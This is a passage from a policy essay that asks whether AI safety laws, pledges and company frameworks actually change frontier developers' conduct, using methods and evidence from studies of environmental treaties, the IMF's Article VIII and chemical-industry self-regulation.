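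In the June 2026 essay, Amodei says transparency is no longer enough. He wants mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for four kinds of risk, and he wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. On his account, disclosures will shape the stricter laws that follow. But his main example so far of what changed the debate is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose alarming cyber capabilities would probably have worried governments even without SB 53.

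Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, has a more lasting reason for favoring light rules. As Gallagher summarizes his view, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead and the law's lack of prescription is arguably a strength. Ball had already told Lawfare that transparency about safety plans was a good idea for the industry in general and would help clarify what "reasonable care" meant under SB 1047. Disclosure could therefore also restrain a company by letting a court compare its precautions with those its competitors had published. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* likewise argues that SB 53 leaves room for experimentation while giving the state data on new risks.

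Gallagher accepts that legislators should probably not write technical standards, but doesn't think this means companies must write their own. In American financial accounting, an expert nonprofit sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees it, though AI has no equivalent. Ball's argument is therefore a stronger case against detailed statutes than for leaving the standards to each developer.

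Sceptics can also ask what law would have passed if companies had never offered their frameworks as a model. Another commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that some safety advocates wanted direct limits on the computing power used in training, while most of the field's effort went into evaluations and conditional promises. Someone replied that there was roughly no political appetite for such limits. If that is right, the frameworks probably made some law possible, but if not, they may have helped a weak law replace a stronger one.

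### Whether it helps to have many rules

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a loosely connected set of institutions that deal with one subject and have no overall hierarchy. Keohane and Victor argue in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010) that such an arrangement can work better than any comprehensive treaty that governments would accept. Different countries can take on different obligations, and each institution can change at its own speed. When nobody knows which approach is best, governments can try several and keep the ones that work.

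A single institution can also fail to correct its mistakes. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could earn credits by paying for emissions cuts in poorer ones. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits did not represent real cuts, but the politics of the UN process made the system very hard to repair. In a small parallel from AI, New York's legislators dropped their audit requirement under pressure from industry, but Illinois could still pass one.

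Keohane and Victor warn of gridlock and a race to the bottom, and they do not claim that fragmentation is good in itself. They ask whether the parts of a complex support one another and whether anyone can hold the participants to account. In a London lecture of the same title, Keohane (2010) called regime complexes the best available option under the political conditions of the time, but said an optimal comprehensive regime would be better.

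Victor described the dangers in more detail in his earlier work with Raustiala on plant genes. Developing countries took the issue to the UN's food agency, where they had the most influence, and in 1983 secured a declaration that plant genes were the common heritage of mankind. The United States preferred trade negotiations, where it could offer market access in return for stronger patent rights. Developing countries then used a biodiversity treaty to undercut some of those rights, even though the trade and biodiversity agreements had broadly the same members. Raustiala and Victor call the deliberate creation of such conflicts "strategic inconsistency". Governments took about a decade to reach a compromise for the main food crops.

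A developer that dislikes California's law, SB 53, could similarly turn to the federal government. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) suggests that SB 53 could serve as a national blueprint, but even a federal law modeled on it might lower the standard if it displaced Illinois's audits.

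Pratt (2018), in *Race to the Bottom*, tries to explain when overlap helps, which he measures by how much states actually change their policies. In his model, a state meets an institution's standard if it gains more from doing so than it loses by changing its policy.

The same reasoning applies to the testing example. Suppose a developer would voluntarily give outside testers 10 days, and would add up to 25 more to get official approval. If the only approving body requires 30 days, the developer adds 20. If a second body offers equally valuable approval for 15 days, the developer chooses that body and adds only 5. But if the second body's approval is worth only 8 extra days to the developer, it does better with the stricter body, because the value of approval then exceeds the added testing by 5 days rather than 3.

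Overlap can deepen cooperation when stricter institutions offer more valuable rewards. Pratt finds this pattern in election monitoring, where approval from a demanding observer is stronger evidence that an election was fair. Development banks offer much the same loans, so he expected that having more banks would weaken reform, but he found no discernible effect either way. The evidence is therefore stronger for his claim that overlap can deepen cooperation than for his claim that it can undermine it.

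AI laws differ from both cases because a developer often can't choose among them. A developer that sells in Europe and falls under SB 53 must satisfy both sets of rules, and if it uses the same safeguards everywhere, it will tend to follow the stricter rule. Pratt's model fits voluntary arrangements better, since a company can choose which testers to work with and which codes to sign. In those arrangements, it matters whether the more demanding body can offer something valuable, such as an easier way to show compliance with European law.

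Overlap also makes it hard to tell how much any one arrangement contributes. Suppose the developer would give testers 10 days without any rules, and a summit pledge, a state law or a European code would each be enough to raise this to 30. With all three in place, removing any one changes nothing, so each appears to have no effect, although together they add 20 days. The same test can overcount effects when arrangements depend on each other. If the developer gives the extra 20 days only because a testing institute asks for them and a law makes refusal risky, removing either one loses all 20. Crediting each with 20 days would then give a total of 40, twice what the testers gained.

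## Estimating what developers would have done without the rules

Sceptics and defenders of the patchwork can accept the same public record and still disagree, because they make different assumptions about what developers would have done without the rules. Nobody can observe that, so any judgement about whether the rules restrain developers depends heavily on how well it can be estimated.

Researchers who study environmental treaties have worked on this problem since the early 1990s. Their best-known proposal is a formula called the Oslo-Potsdam solution.

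### A score for effectiveness

The formula uses three quantities, two of which appeared in the earlier testing example: *a*, the time outside testers actually get with a model, and *b*, the time they would have had without the rules. The third, *c*, is the most that ideal rules could have achieved, which the formula's authors call the collective optimum. Effectiveness is then

*E* = (*a* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*).

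The score is the difference the rules made divided by the largest difference any rules could have made. A score of 0 means the rules changed nothing, and 1 means they did as well as any rules could.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that outside testers get four weeks with a new model, that they would have had two weeks without the rules, and that ten weeks is the best achievable. The score is (4 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 0.25. If the testers would have had four weeks anyway, the score is zero. Setting the baseline at three weeks instead of two gives 0.14, so a one-week error nearly halves the score.

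*Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, by Helm and Sprinz, applies the formula to European agreements on acid rain. A 1985 protocol required its members to cut sulphur emissions to 30 percent below their 1980 level by 1993. To estimate the baseline, research teams in ten countries interviewed officials, environmental groups and academics, and Helm and Sprinz averaged the answers with those of a long-standing expert on the agreements. By this estimate, Europe would have cut its emissions by 41 percent without any international regime. It actually cut them by 49 percent, and the best achievable cut was 62 percent, which gives a score of 0.39.

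The estimated baseline was already well past the protocol's target. Crediting the protocol with the whole 49 percent reduction would overstate its effect by a factor of about six, since only 8 points came from the regime. But the score also depends on Helm and Sprinz's assumption that each extra unit of pollution does more harm than the last. If every unit does the same harm, the best achievable cut rises to 76 percent and the score falls to 0.24, even though no country did anything differently.

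Young (2001), in *Inferences and Indices*, criticized both reference points. Helm and Sprinz had treated the baseline as a Nash equilibrium, in which each country does what is best for itself given what the others do. Young pointed out that some situations have several such equilibria, so the theory may not identify a single baseline. He also thought it ignored the possibility that countries would cooperate without a regime, which would set the baseline too low and make regimes look more effective than they are. Governments' choices are only one influence on pollution, alongside population, economic growth and technology. He also doubted that experts could supply reliable estimates.

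Young called the optimum "an essentially contested concept". An economist might place it where further pollution cuts would cost more than they save, while an ecologist might place it at the pollution level where damage to lakes and forests begins. A score built on a single goal also ignores side effects, so a regime that does more harm than good overall could still score well.

In *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal conceded that there may be several equilibria and that no such model can include every relevant force. They denied that a Nash equilibrium rules out all cooperation, and pointed out that the experts they relied on had known how far governments were already cooperating. They also argued that critics should offer something better, since any theory of politics leaves things out.

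In their most useful reply for AI, they distinguish estimating the exact size of an effect from predicting its direction. A comparison between two periods or two regimes can still get the direction right, but only if the baseline is wrong by about the same amount each time. Suppose that over two years testing time rises from four weeks to five, while the true baseline rises from two weeks to four because more capable models alarm the developers themselves. The effect of the rules has shrunk from two weeks to one, but an analyst who leaves the baseline at two weeks will conclude that it has grown to three. Models change so quickly that errors of this kind are hard to rule out.

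Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, replied that the revised formula still solved neither problem, and rejected the argument that a faulty measure is better than none. In a rejoinder, *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003) called their formula imperfect rather than fundamentally flawed. The two sides disagreed more about measurement than about whether treaties work. Young and Underdal later wrote *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* with Breitmeier, and the three concluded from two large projects that regimes do make a difference.

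There is no agreed optimum for AI. Ten weeks of outside testing might be too little for a model that can help design a pathogen and a waste of time for one that can't. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling 2025) offers a possible substitute. In that assessment, a company that adopted every leading practice already found among its peers would score 51 percent, almost triple the median. This at least shows what companies can do now, but it is a score for documents, and there is no matching estimate of what the median would have been without the overlapping rules.

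Whether the rules restrained anyone depends only on the numerator, *a* − *b*, so the optimum matters less for that question. But a poor estimate of the baseline makes any answer unreliable.

### Comparisons across time and between companies

An analyst first has to decide which arrangements to assume never existed. Hovi and colleagues recommend changing as little of the actual history as possible. A baseline for the Seoul pledge therefore keeps Anthropic's 2023 policy, public worry about AI and the race between companies. A baseline for all the arrangements together removes the company policies too, and will usually give a larger effect. Either baseline is legitimate, depending on whether the analyst wants to estimate the effect of the pledge alone or of all the arrangements.

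The easiest baseline is what developers did before the rule, but it misleads when other conditions change at the same time. Helm and Sprinz (1999) show this with sulphur emissions in Eastern Europe, which fell sharply in the decade after the 1985 protocol. The region's economies also collapsed in that decade, which might account for virtually all of the fall. In AI, changes in the technology are an equally large confounder. A developer whose new model gives useful advice on biological weapons has reasons to test it that no developer had before 2023, whether or not it has signed anything. Fiercer competition gives developers reasons to test less, so a before-and-after comparison can also hide a real effect.

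Shortening the period helps somewhat, because less else changes in a month than in two years, but the rule has also had less time to work. Downs and colleagues suggested carrying an earlier trend forward, but that requires an earlier trend. Frontier developers release only a few major models each, and their testing practices before 2023 form a short and uneven series.

Comparing signatories with companies that didn't sign helps separate the pledge's effect from that of technological change, which both groups experience. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that signatories increase outside testing from two weeks to five while the others go from one week to three. The signatories added three weeks and the others two, so the estimated effect of the pledge is one week. This assumes the signatories would also have added two weeks without the pledge.

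Copying could also produce these numbers. Perhaps no company would have changed anything without the pledge, and the companies outside it added two weeks because their customers started to expect what the signatories offered. In that case, the pledge added three weeks at the companies that signed and two at those that didn't, but the comparison still shows an effect of one week. The more a rule spreads beyond its members, the more this method underestimates its effect.

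The comparison also needs enough companies outside the pledge. All the leading American developers signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek did not, but it works under Chinese law and made a similar pledge at home in December 2024, so it can hardly show what a developer would do without rules. With so few companies, any result would be weak evidence. If seven of the eight developers that matter have signed, the one that hasn't will show the smallest increase about one time in eight by chance alone. Statistical models that separate a regime's effect from other influences also need more cases. Researchers have compared more than a hundred environmental regimes and parts of regimes, but there is only one AI patchwork, with about twenty companies in its largest pledge.

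Interviews, which Helm and Sprinz used, don't need a comparison group. But a developer's own staff know the most about its plans, and they have an interest in the answer. Interviewing several groups, as Helm and Sprinz did for sulphur, reduces the influence of any one of them, but averaging their estimates can hide how much they disagree. Hovi and colleagues suggest looking at the whole spread of estimates. If informed people put the baseline in the testing example anywhere from one week to four, the result is a range of scores from 0.33 to 0.

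A sudden interruption to a governance arrangement is sometimes more informative. A court might suspend a law, or a testing institute might lose access to models, as AISI did in 2026. If developers become less careful when the arrangement stops and more careful when it resumes, and nothing else changes on those dates, the arrangement was probably responsible.

Some of the change after a rule lapses may be automatic. When an institute can't test, outside testing falls regardless of what the developer wants, so it is more useful to check whether the developer hires other testers or launches sooner. A developer that expects the rule to return may not change its routine. Overlapping rules may also keep its conduct steady and hide the effect of the lapse. If the lapse affects only one company, and that company releases a new kind of model in the same month, there is no good way to separate the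 effects of the two events.

Deadlines, such as the one in the Seoul commitments, offer another comparison, because companies acting for separate reasons would be unlikely to all finish just before a deadline.

### The rush before the Paris summit

The Seoul signatories had until the next summit to publish their frameworks. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as February 10, 2025, the day the summit opened in Paris. METR counted twelve frameworks, which the table sorts by when they first appeared.

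| Period | Companies that published a first framework | Number |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 20, 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3 |
| May 21, 2024, to February 2, 2025 | Magic, Naver | 2 |
| February 3 to 10, 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon | 5 |
| February 11 to the end of March 2025 | xAI (draft), Nvidia | 2 |
| April to December 2025 | None | 0 |

Some of these dates are more certain than others. A copy of METR's list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* dates Meta's framework to February 3 and Microsoft's to February 8. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* appears to list companies in order of publication. If so, Magic and Naver published before Meta, and G42 and Cohere published between Meta and Microsoft. The file name of Amazon's framework suggests the company finished it on February 9. The xAI draft that METR linked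 to in March has February 20 in its file name, though an earlier copy may have been public by the deadline. Nvidia is last in the list, and its framework was out by March.

Thirteen of the sixteen original signatories had no framework when they signed. Six of them (Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon) seem to have met the deadline. xAI had at best an incomplete draft. By December 2025, the other six had still published nothing that METR counted as a framework. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had published none at all, while IBM had summarized its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. 01.AI and Minimax, which joined the pledge later, had no framework either.

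Nine companies published a first framework between the Seoul summit and the end of March 2025, five of them in the last eight days before the deadline. At an even pace over those ten months, about 0.2 frameworks would have appeared in an average eight-day period. The companies watched one another, so the dates are not independent and a formal test of significance would overstate the evidence. But it is hard to believe that five companies in three countries finished in those eight days by coincidence.

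The three companies that already had frameworks provide a rough comparison, because the deadline didn't require a first framework from them. Google DeepMind published a new version in February 2025, Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024 and March 2025, and OpenAI revised its own in April 2025. These dates were less concentrated around the summit than those of the companies that still owed a framework, although three companies are too few to show much.

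There is a good case that Meta's earlier promise affected when it published its framework. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) observed that the release was not entirely Meta's choice, because the company had already committed to it in Seoul. But ministers and journalists pay attention to summits, so a company with a finished framework might wait for a summit to publish it even if it had promised nothing. A deadline can also delay publication. Without a reason to wait until February, Meta might have published in October 2024.

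It is much less clear whether the pledge caused companies to write frameworks they would never otherwise have written. If the deadline had only sped up frameworks that were already planned, a gap in new ones should have followed, and METR recorded no new companies from April to December. But the same gap would appear if the pledge had produced the frameworks and the remaining companies didn't care about it. A public deadline with no penalty was not enough by itself to get frameworks from six of the original signatories, even Mistral AI, whose home country hosted the summit.

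Comparing companies that signed the pledge with those that didn't does not help either. All twelve companies with frameworks were signatories. Signing may have led them to write the frameworks, but it is equally possible that the companies willing to sign were those that wanted a framework anyway. Magic looks like an example of the second possibility, because its framework seems to have come out before Meta's, while the UK government added further companies to its published list of signatories only on February 7, 2025.

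We can't tell from these dates whether anyone at the companies worked differently afterward; that requires evidence from inside the companies. Even on paper, several frameworks left part of the promise unfulfilled. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of it.

### Dated traces inside a single case

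Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by looking for the dated records that each rival explanation predicts. It needs no comparison group, which makes it attractive when there are few companies and nearly all of them have signed on to the rules. Suppose a developer postpones a launch by three weeks. Its safety framework may have required more testing, or the product may not have been ready. An investigator writes down what each explanation predicts about drafts, meetings, messages and test results, then checks those predictions against the records.

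Political scientists distinguish tests of an explanation by how much passing or failing proves. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing does little to confirm it. For example, if the framework caused the delay, whoever decided to delay must have known what the framework required. If they didn't know, the explanation is almost certainly wrong, but even if they did, they may have delayed for another reason. Many hoop tests check timing. The claim that the Seoul pledge caused Anthropic to write its first framework fails such a test, because the framework came out eight months before the pledge.

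Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation, but failing one weakens it only slightly. An example of a smoking gun would be a memo, written before the decision, in which the launch team says it must wait because the framework requires another test. People often decide things in conversation, so the absence of such a memo is only weak evidence against the explanation.

Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of evidence should change someone's mind. Let *H* be the claim that the rule caused the delay, and *E* a piece of evidence. Then

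P(*H* given *E*) = P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) / [P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*E* given not *H*) × P(not *H*)].

Suppose someone is 30 percent confident that a rule constrains a developer, then learns that the developer has delayed a model without explaining why. Suppose also that such a delay is 60 percent likely if the rule constrains the developer and, because models run late for many reasons, 40 percent likely if it doesn't. The person's confidence then rises to (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7), or only about 39 percent.

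Now suppose the person finds a dated internal memo giving the rule as the reason for the delay. Even if the rule does constrain the developer, there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that anyone wrote such a memo and that it came to light. If the rule doesn't, the chance is only 3 percent. The person's confidence that the rule constrains the developer therefore rises from 30 percent to 81 percent (0.3 × 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.03 × 0.7) = 0.09 / 0.111 ≈ 0.81).

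The memo is less likely to be found than the delay, whether or not the rule constrains the developer. It is stronger evidence because it is ten times as likely if the rule constrains the developer as if it doesn't, whereas the delay is only one and a half times as likely. If the person searches for a memo and finds none, confidence that the rule constrains the developer falls from 30 percent to about 24 percent. A small drop is expected when a smoking-gun test fails. For a hoop test, suppose the decision makers had a 95 percent chance of knowing the rule if it constrained the developer and a 60 percent chance if it didn't. Learning that they knew it raises confidence from 30 percent to 40 percent, and learning that they didn't lowers it to 5 percent.

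Six ambiguous delays would provide as much evidence as one memo, but only if the delays were independent. They would provide much less if the companies watch one another's launch dates or are all waiting for the same shipment of chips.

The calculation also shows which evidence could bring the two sides closer together. Suppose a sceptic initially puts the probability that the rule constrained the developer at 10 percent, and a defender puts it at 60. After the unexplained delay, their estimates rise to 14 and 69 percent, so they still disagree. After the memo, the estimates are 53 and 94 percent, so both think the rule more likely than not constrained the developer.

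These probabilities are invented, and in a real case somebody has to choose them. Helm and Sprinz complained that process tracing depends heavily on the researcher's judgment. Young's *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* justifies some of this worry. Political scientists who trace the history of single regimes tend to find that the regimes matter, while economists who do quantitative case studies tend to doubt it. Young suspects that both groups' prior attitudes play a part, and he recommends combining methods. Writing the probabilities down lets a critic object to a particular number, though it doesn't make them objective. It also helps if the investigator chooses them before seeing the documents, preferably together with somebody who expects the opposite result.

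The 3 percent figure is probably the easiest to challenge. A company that expects regulators or courts to read its files has a reason to mention the rule in them, even when it is delaying for commercial reasons. If that raises the chance of a misleading memo from 3 percent to 15 percent, the memo lifts confidence only to 46 percent. A message between two engineers who expected nobody else to read it would be better evidence than a memo that lawyers had reviewed.

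The same calculation applies to the Seoul deadline. Take one company that published its framework in the final eight days. If the summit determined the date, publication in those days was perhaps 50 percent likely. If the summit had no effect on the date, the chance was about 2.5 percent, or eight days out of some 315. Someone who was 30 percent confident that the summit influenced the timing should now be about 90 percent confident. The date gives far less support to the claim that the company would never have written a framework without the pledge. A company that had always planned one might well have saved it for the summit, so publication in those days might be 40 percent likely even if the claim is false. On these numbers, the date raises confidence in this stronger claim from 30 percent to only 35 percent.

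## What controlled studies of treaties and voluntary industry codes found

AI governance has few cases to study and little data on them. Some older treaties and industry codes are easier to study because more than a hundred countries or companies could join, many did not, and there are records of what both groups did. Researchers have used these records to separate screening, in which a rule attracts parties that already meant to comply, from constraining, in which a rule causes a party to act differently than it otherwise would have.

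### The IMF's rule against payment restrictions

Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) founding treaty agree not to restrict current payments, such as those for imports or interest on foreign debt. Members can delay accepting it indefinitely, but they can't formally withdraw once they have accepted. Complying can be difficult, because a government running out of foreign currency may want to ration what is left. The IMF publishes data on restrictions, so researchers can tell which countries broke the agreement, but the IMF seldom punishes them.

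Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used these data to study 133 countries. Those that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 percent for the others. This 50-point gap is a poor measure of the treaty's effect, because richer countries and those that depended more on trade accepted sooner. Simmons therefore used a statistical model to compare countries with similar growth, reserves, trade conditions and recent history of restrictions. One year after a country's last restrictions, the estimated chance of new ones was 87 percent without the commitment and 69 percent with it, a difference of 18 points. The difference peaked at about 27 points after two years and had almost vanished after six.

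Simmons credits the markets with enforcing the rule. A government that has just lifted its restrictions has to persuade investors that it won't bring them back, and a public legal promise makes doing so more damaging. Countries that borrowed from the IMF were more likely to restrict payments, which is hard to explain if the IMF was using its loans to demand compliance. Governments also broke Article VIII far more often when others in their region did. An AI developer that loosens a safeguard because a rival has loosened its own would fit the same pattern.

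Governments may both accept Article VIII and keep to it because they already favor open markets, in which case their convictions would explain their compliance better than the treaty does. Simmons replies that the commitment is permanent, and that no government could have foreseen every crisis of the following decades when it signed. She also modeled which countries accept Article VIII and how soon, but acknowledges in a footnote that she did not correct for this selection when she estimated the commitment's effect on restrictions.

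*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) started from that gap and reanalyzed the same data. The timing raised doubts about whether signing had changed countries' behavior. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signing. The IMF usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions. Even long before signing, future signatories restricted payments less than countries that never signed.

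Von Stein's model has three equations, which predict whether a country signs, whether a signatory restricts payments, and whether a nonsignatory does. A government's belief in open markets, which the model doesn't measure, would make it more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments. The unmeasured influences on signing and on restricting payments would then be negatively correlated, and an ordinary comparison of signatories with nonsignatories would overstate the treaty's effect. Von Stein estimated this correlation at −0.53 for signatories. For nonsignatories it was −0.34, which could be due to chance.

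The model then predicted the behavior of an average nonsignatory twice, first as it was and then as if it had signed, with the unmeasured conditions held constant. Signing lowered the predicted probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and barely changed it after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because qualifying takes enough political effort to deter governments that don't intend to comply. A signature therefore gives investors accurate information about a government but does little to change its behavior.

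A pledge by AI developers could likewise help governments and customers identify the careful companies, but only if signing is burdensome enough to deter careless ones. The Seoul commitments evidently did not deter them, since by December 2025 six of the sixteen original signatories had published nothing that METR counted as a safety framework.

### How much depended on the statistics

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign in good faith and later face a crisis that tempts it to break its word. Because it has staked its reputation, it will then try harder than an uncommitted government to avoid restricting payments. They add that countries may improve before signing because they plan to sign, in which case the treaty deserves some credit for that improvement too. Von Stein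 had doubted this because countries restricted payments more in the years after signing than in the year they signed, and a government building a reputation would be unlikely to relax so soon.

Their other objections are statistical. Von Stein's signing equation includes a variable that equals one only for countries that have already signed. That variable predicts signing perfectly, so the method cannot produce valid estimates. The model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 0.999999. It also assumes that the unmeasured influences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, which nobody can check.

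Simmons and Hopkins then measured how much of the disagreement came from selection. They reran von Stein's model with both correlations set to zero, as if no unmeasured factor influenced both signing and restrictions. One year after the last restrictions, the estimated effect was 16.4 points, compared with 12.9 when the correlations could vary, so selection explained only 3.5 points. The way each model accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions mattered much more. When they used von Stein's method for this in Simmons's original model, the estimate fell by more than half, to 12.4 points. They considered both methods reasonable.

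To depend less on such choices, they matched countries before comparing them. They took the six-year window in which each of 66 countries first signed, then searched 1,634 other six-year windows for countries that had looked the same beforehand but didn't sign. Most of these were useless for comparison, because the average candidate's chance of signing, judging by measured characteristics, was 2 percent, against 43 percent for the countries that did sign. Between 42 and 47 signatories had a good match. The matched groups were also alike in openness to foreign capital and membership in the world trade system, two signs of a government's will to open its economy.

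In the matched groups, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signing and 24.2 points in the year after. The 95 percent confidence intervals were wide, from −0.7 to 35.6 points for the first year and from 3.9 to 43.1 for the second.

| Estimate | Reduction in the chance of payment restrictions |
|---|---|
| Raw difference between signatories and others | 50 points |
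| Simmons | 18 points one year after the last restrictions, 27 after two, almost none after six |
| von Stein | 13 points in the first year without restrictions, almost none afterward |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 in the year after |

Matching can't rule out differences that nobody measured, and it reveals little about the signatories that had no match. The interval for the second year also includes both von Stein's 13 points and Simmons's 27, so it doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth. Still, even the most sceptical of these studies found some constraint just after a country had lifted its restrictions, when it was most likely to reimpose them. If AI pledges work the same way, an effect is most likely to show in the first year or two after a developer adopts an expensive safeguard. After that, the developer may keep the safeguard out of habit,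 with or without a pledge.

All three studies suggest that the raw gap of 50 points is far too large. Comparing AI developers that have signed a pledge with those that haven't could be just as misleading if the comparison doesn't adjust for who signs.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

American chemical manufacturers offer a closer parallel to company safety frameworks. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the whole industry suffered. In 1989 the manufacturers' trade association responded with a program called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership. The program's codes list more than 100 management practices but let companies set their own pollution targets. The pollution code requires "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. Each year companies assessed their own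 progress and sent the results to the association. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the program, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

King and Lenox had a public record of the outcome, which researchers studying AI governance lack. Since 1987, American manufacturers above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies over ten years, and 130 of these companies were in the program in 1990. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business.

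King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care reduced their relative emissions more slowly than nonmembers did. After 1990 the rest of the industry improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half during the study, so anyone judging the program by that trend alone would have called it a success.

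The evidence that membership did harm is weaker. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and nonmembers was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The program may also have helped indirectly by drawing outside attention to nonmembers. In that case, comparing members with nonmembers would understate its benefits.

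Screening also worked in reverse in the chemical industry. Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, as one might expect, since they had the most reputation to lose, but so were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox suggest that dirtier companies had more to gain from the cover that membership provided. Ignoring selection makes the IMF's rule look more effective than it was, because the rule attracted countries that were already behaving well, but it makes the chemical industry's program look less effective. Either bias is possible in AI. A safety pledge could appeal to the most careful developers or to those that most need to look careful, and a study that assumes one without checking could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

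### What changed after correcting for who joined

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that affected whether a plant was in the program but would not otherwise affect its pollution. For instance, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also enroll its plant in Louisiana. That pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the program. The method assumes that what a company learns at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to reduce pollution at another.

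Before this correction, plants in the program seemed to pollute about 20 percent more per employee than similar plants outside it. Afterward, the difference was only 3 to 5 percent, which could easily be chance. The 95 percent interval ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase, so a substantial reduction was unlikely. In some versions of the analysis, participants polluted 7 to 9 percent more. When the two economists later published the study, using a larger sample, they estimated that the program raised pollution per employee by 15.1 percent. The estimates differ enough between the two versions of the study to warrant some caution. But neither version found that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average, and King and Lenox had found no evidence of a reduction either.

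Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied the same program over the same years and estimated that it prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. When they matched similar plants instead, they estimated 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. These results may differ from those for pollution because accidents are expensive for the company that has them and embarrassing for its competitors, while routine emissions attract less notice. If so, voluntary AI commitments might do more to prevent public failures, such as a chatbot helping with an attack, than to improve precautions that outsiders can't see.

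The program also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical company's accident did less harm to the others after the industry set up the program. This benefit didn't depend on lower emissions. Members can therefore benefit from a code that reassures investors and the public even if it changes little, so their continued membership is weak evidence that the code restrains them.

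### Outside verification did not clearly help

Responsible Care later adopted some of the changes its critics had asked for. The program's vice president, Terry Yosie, told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it was taking the research seriously and had replaced its old codes with a new management system. From 2005 the program required members to obtain third-party certification. King, one of the original critics, wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that more recent research "seems to suggest" that the reforms had a positive effect, but the article he cites is about ISO 14001, a different environmental management standard.

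More direct tests have been disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared changes in emissions at participating plants with changes elsewhere in the industry. On average, certification had no detectable effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison with 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either.

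Certification may have made little difference because auditors can confirm that a company has a management system without finding that it pollutes any less. It was also unlikely to change much because the law already required most of what the program covered. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, 87 percent of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25 percent did by 2002, because regulation had caught up.

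The same may happen with AI developers as US states write safety frameworks into law. Audits like those Illinois will require, which check whether companies follow their own frameworks, could then confirm compliance without making the companies more cautious.

### A government program with an unofficial reward

The 33/50 program is a more hopeful case. The EPA ran it from 1991 to 1995, asking companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, as McGuire and Hoang describe. The pledges were not legally enforceable, and the agency said participants would get no special treatment, according to Resources for the Future's *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*.

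*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) found evidence that regulators scrutinized participants less, that the prospect of this encouraged companies to join, and that the program reduced pollution. Companies in states with more environmentalists were also more likely to take part. Other economists, including Vidovic and Khanna (2011), concluded that the program was ineffective.

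If Innes and Sam are right, an unenforceable promise may still change a company's conduct when the body receiving it has other power over the company. The EU's code of practice openly makes a similar offer by giving developers who sign an easier way to show that they are meeting their legal duties. The US government's voluntary testing may also benefit from the government's power to restrict models by other means. But rewarding AI companies with relaxed scrutiny is risky, because regulators who look less closely at cooperative companies may never learn whether the cooperation was real.

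### Twenty companies and no emissions record

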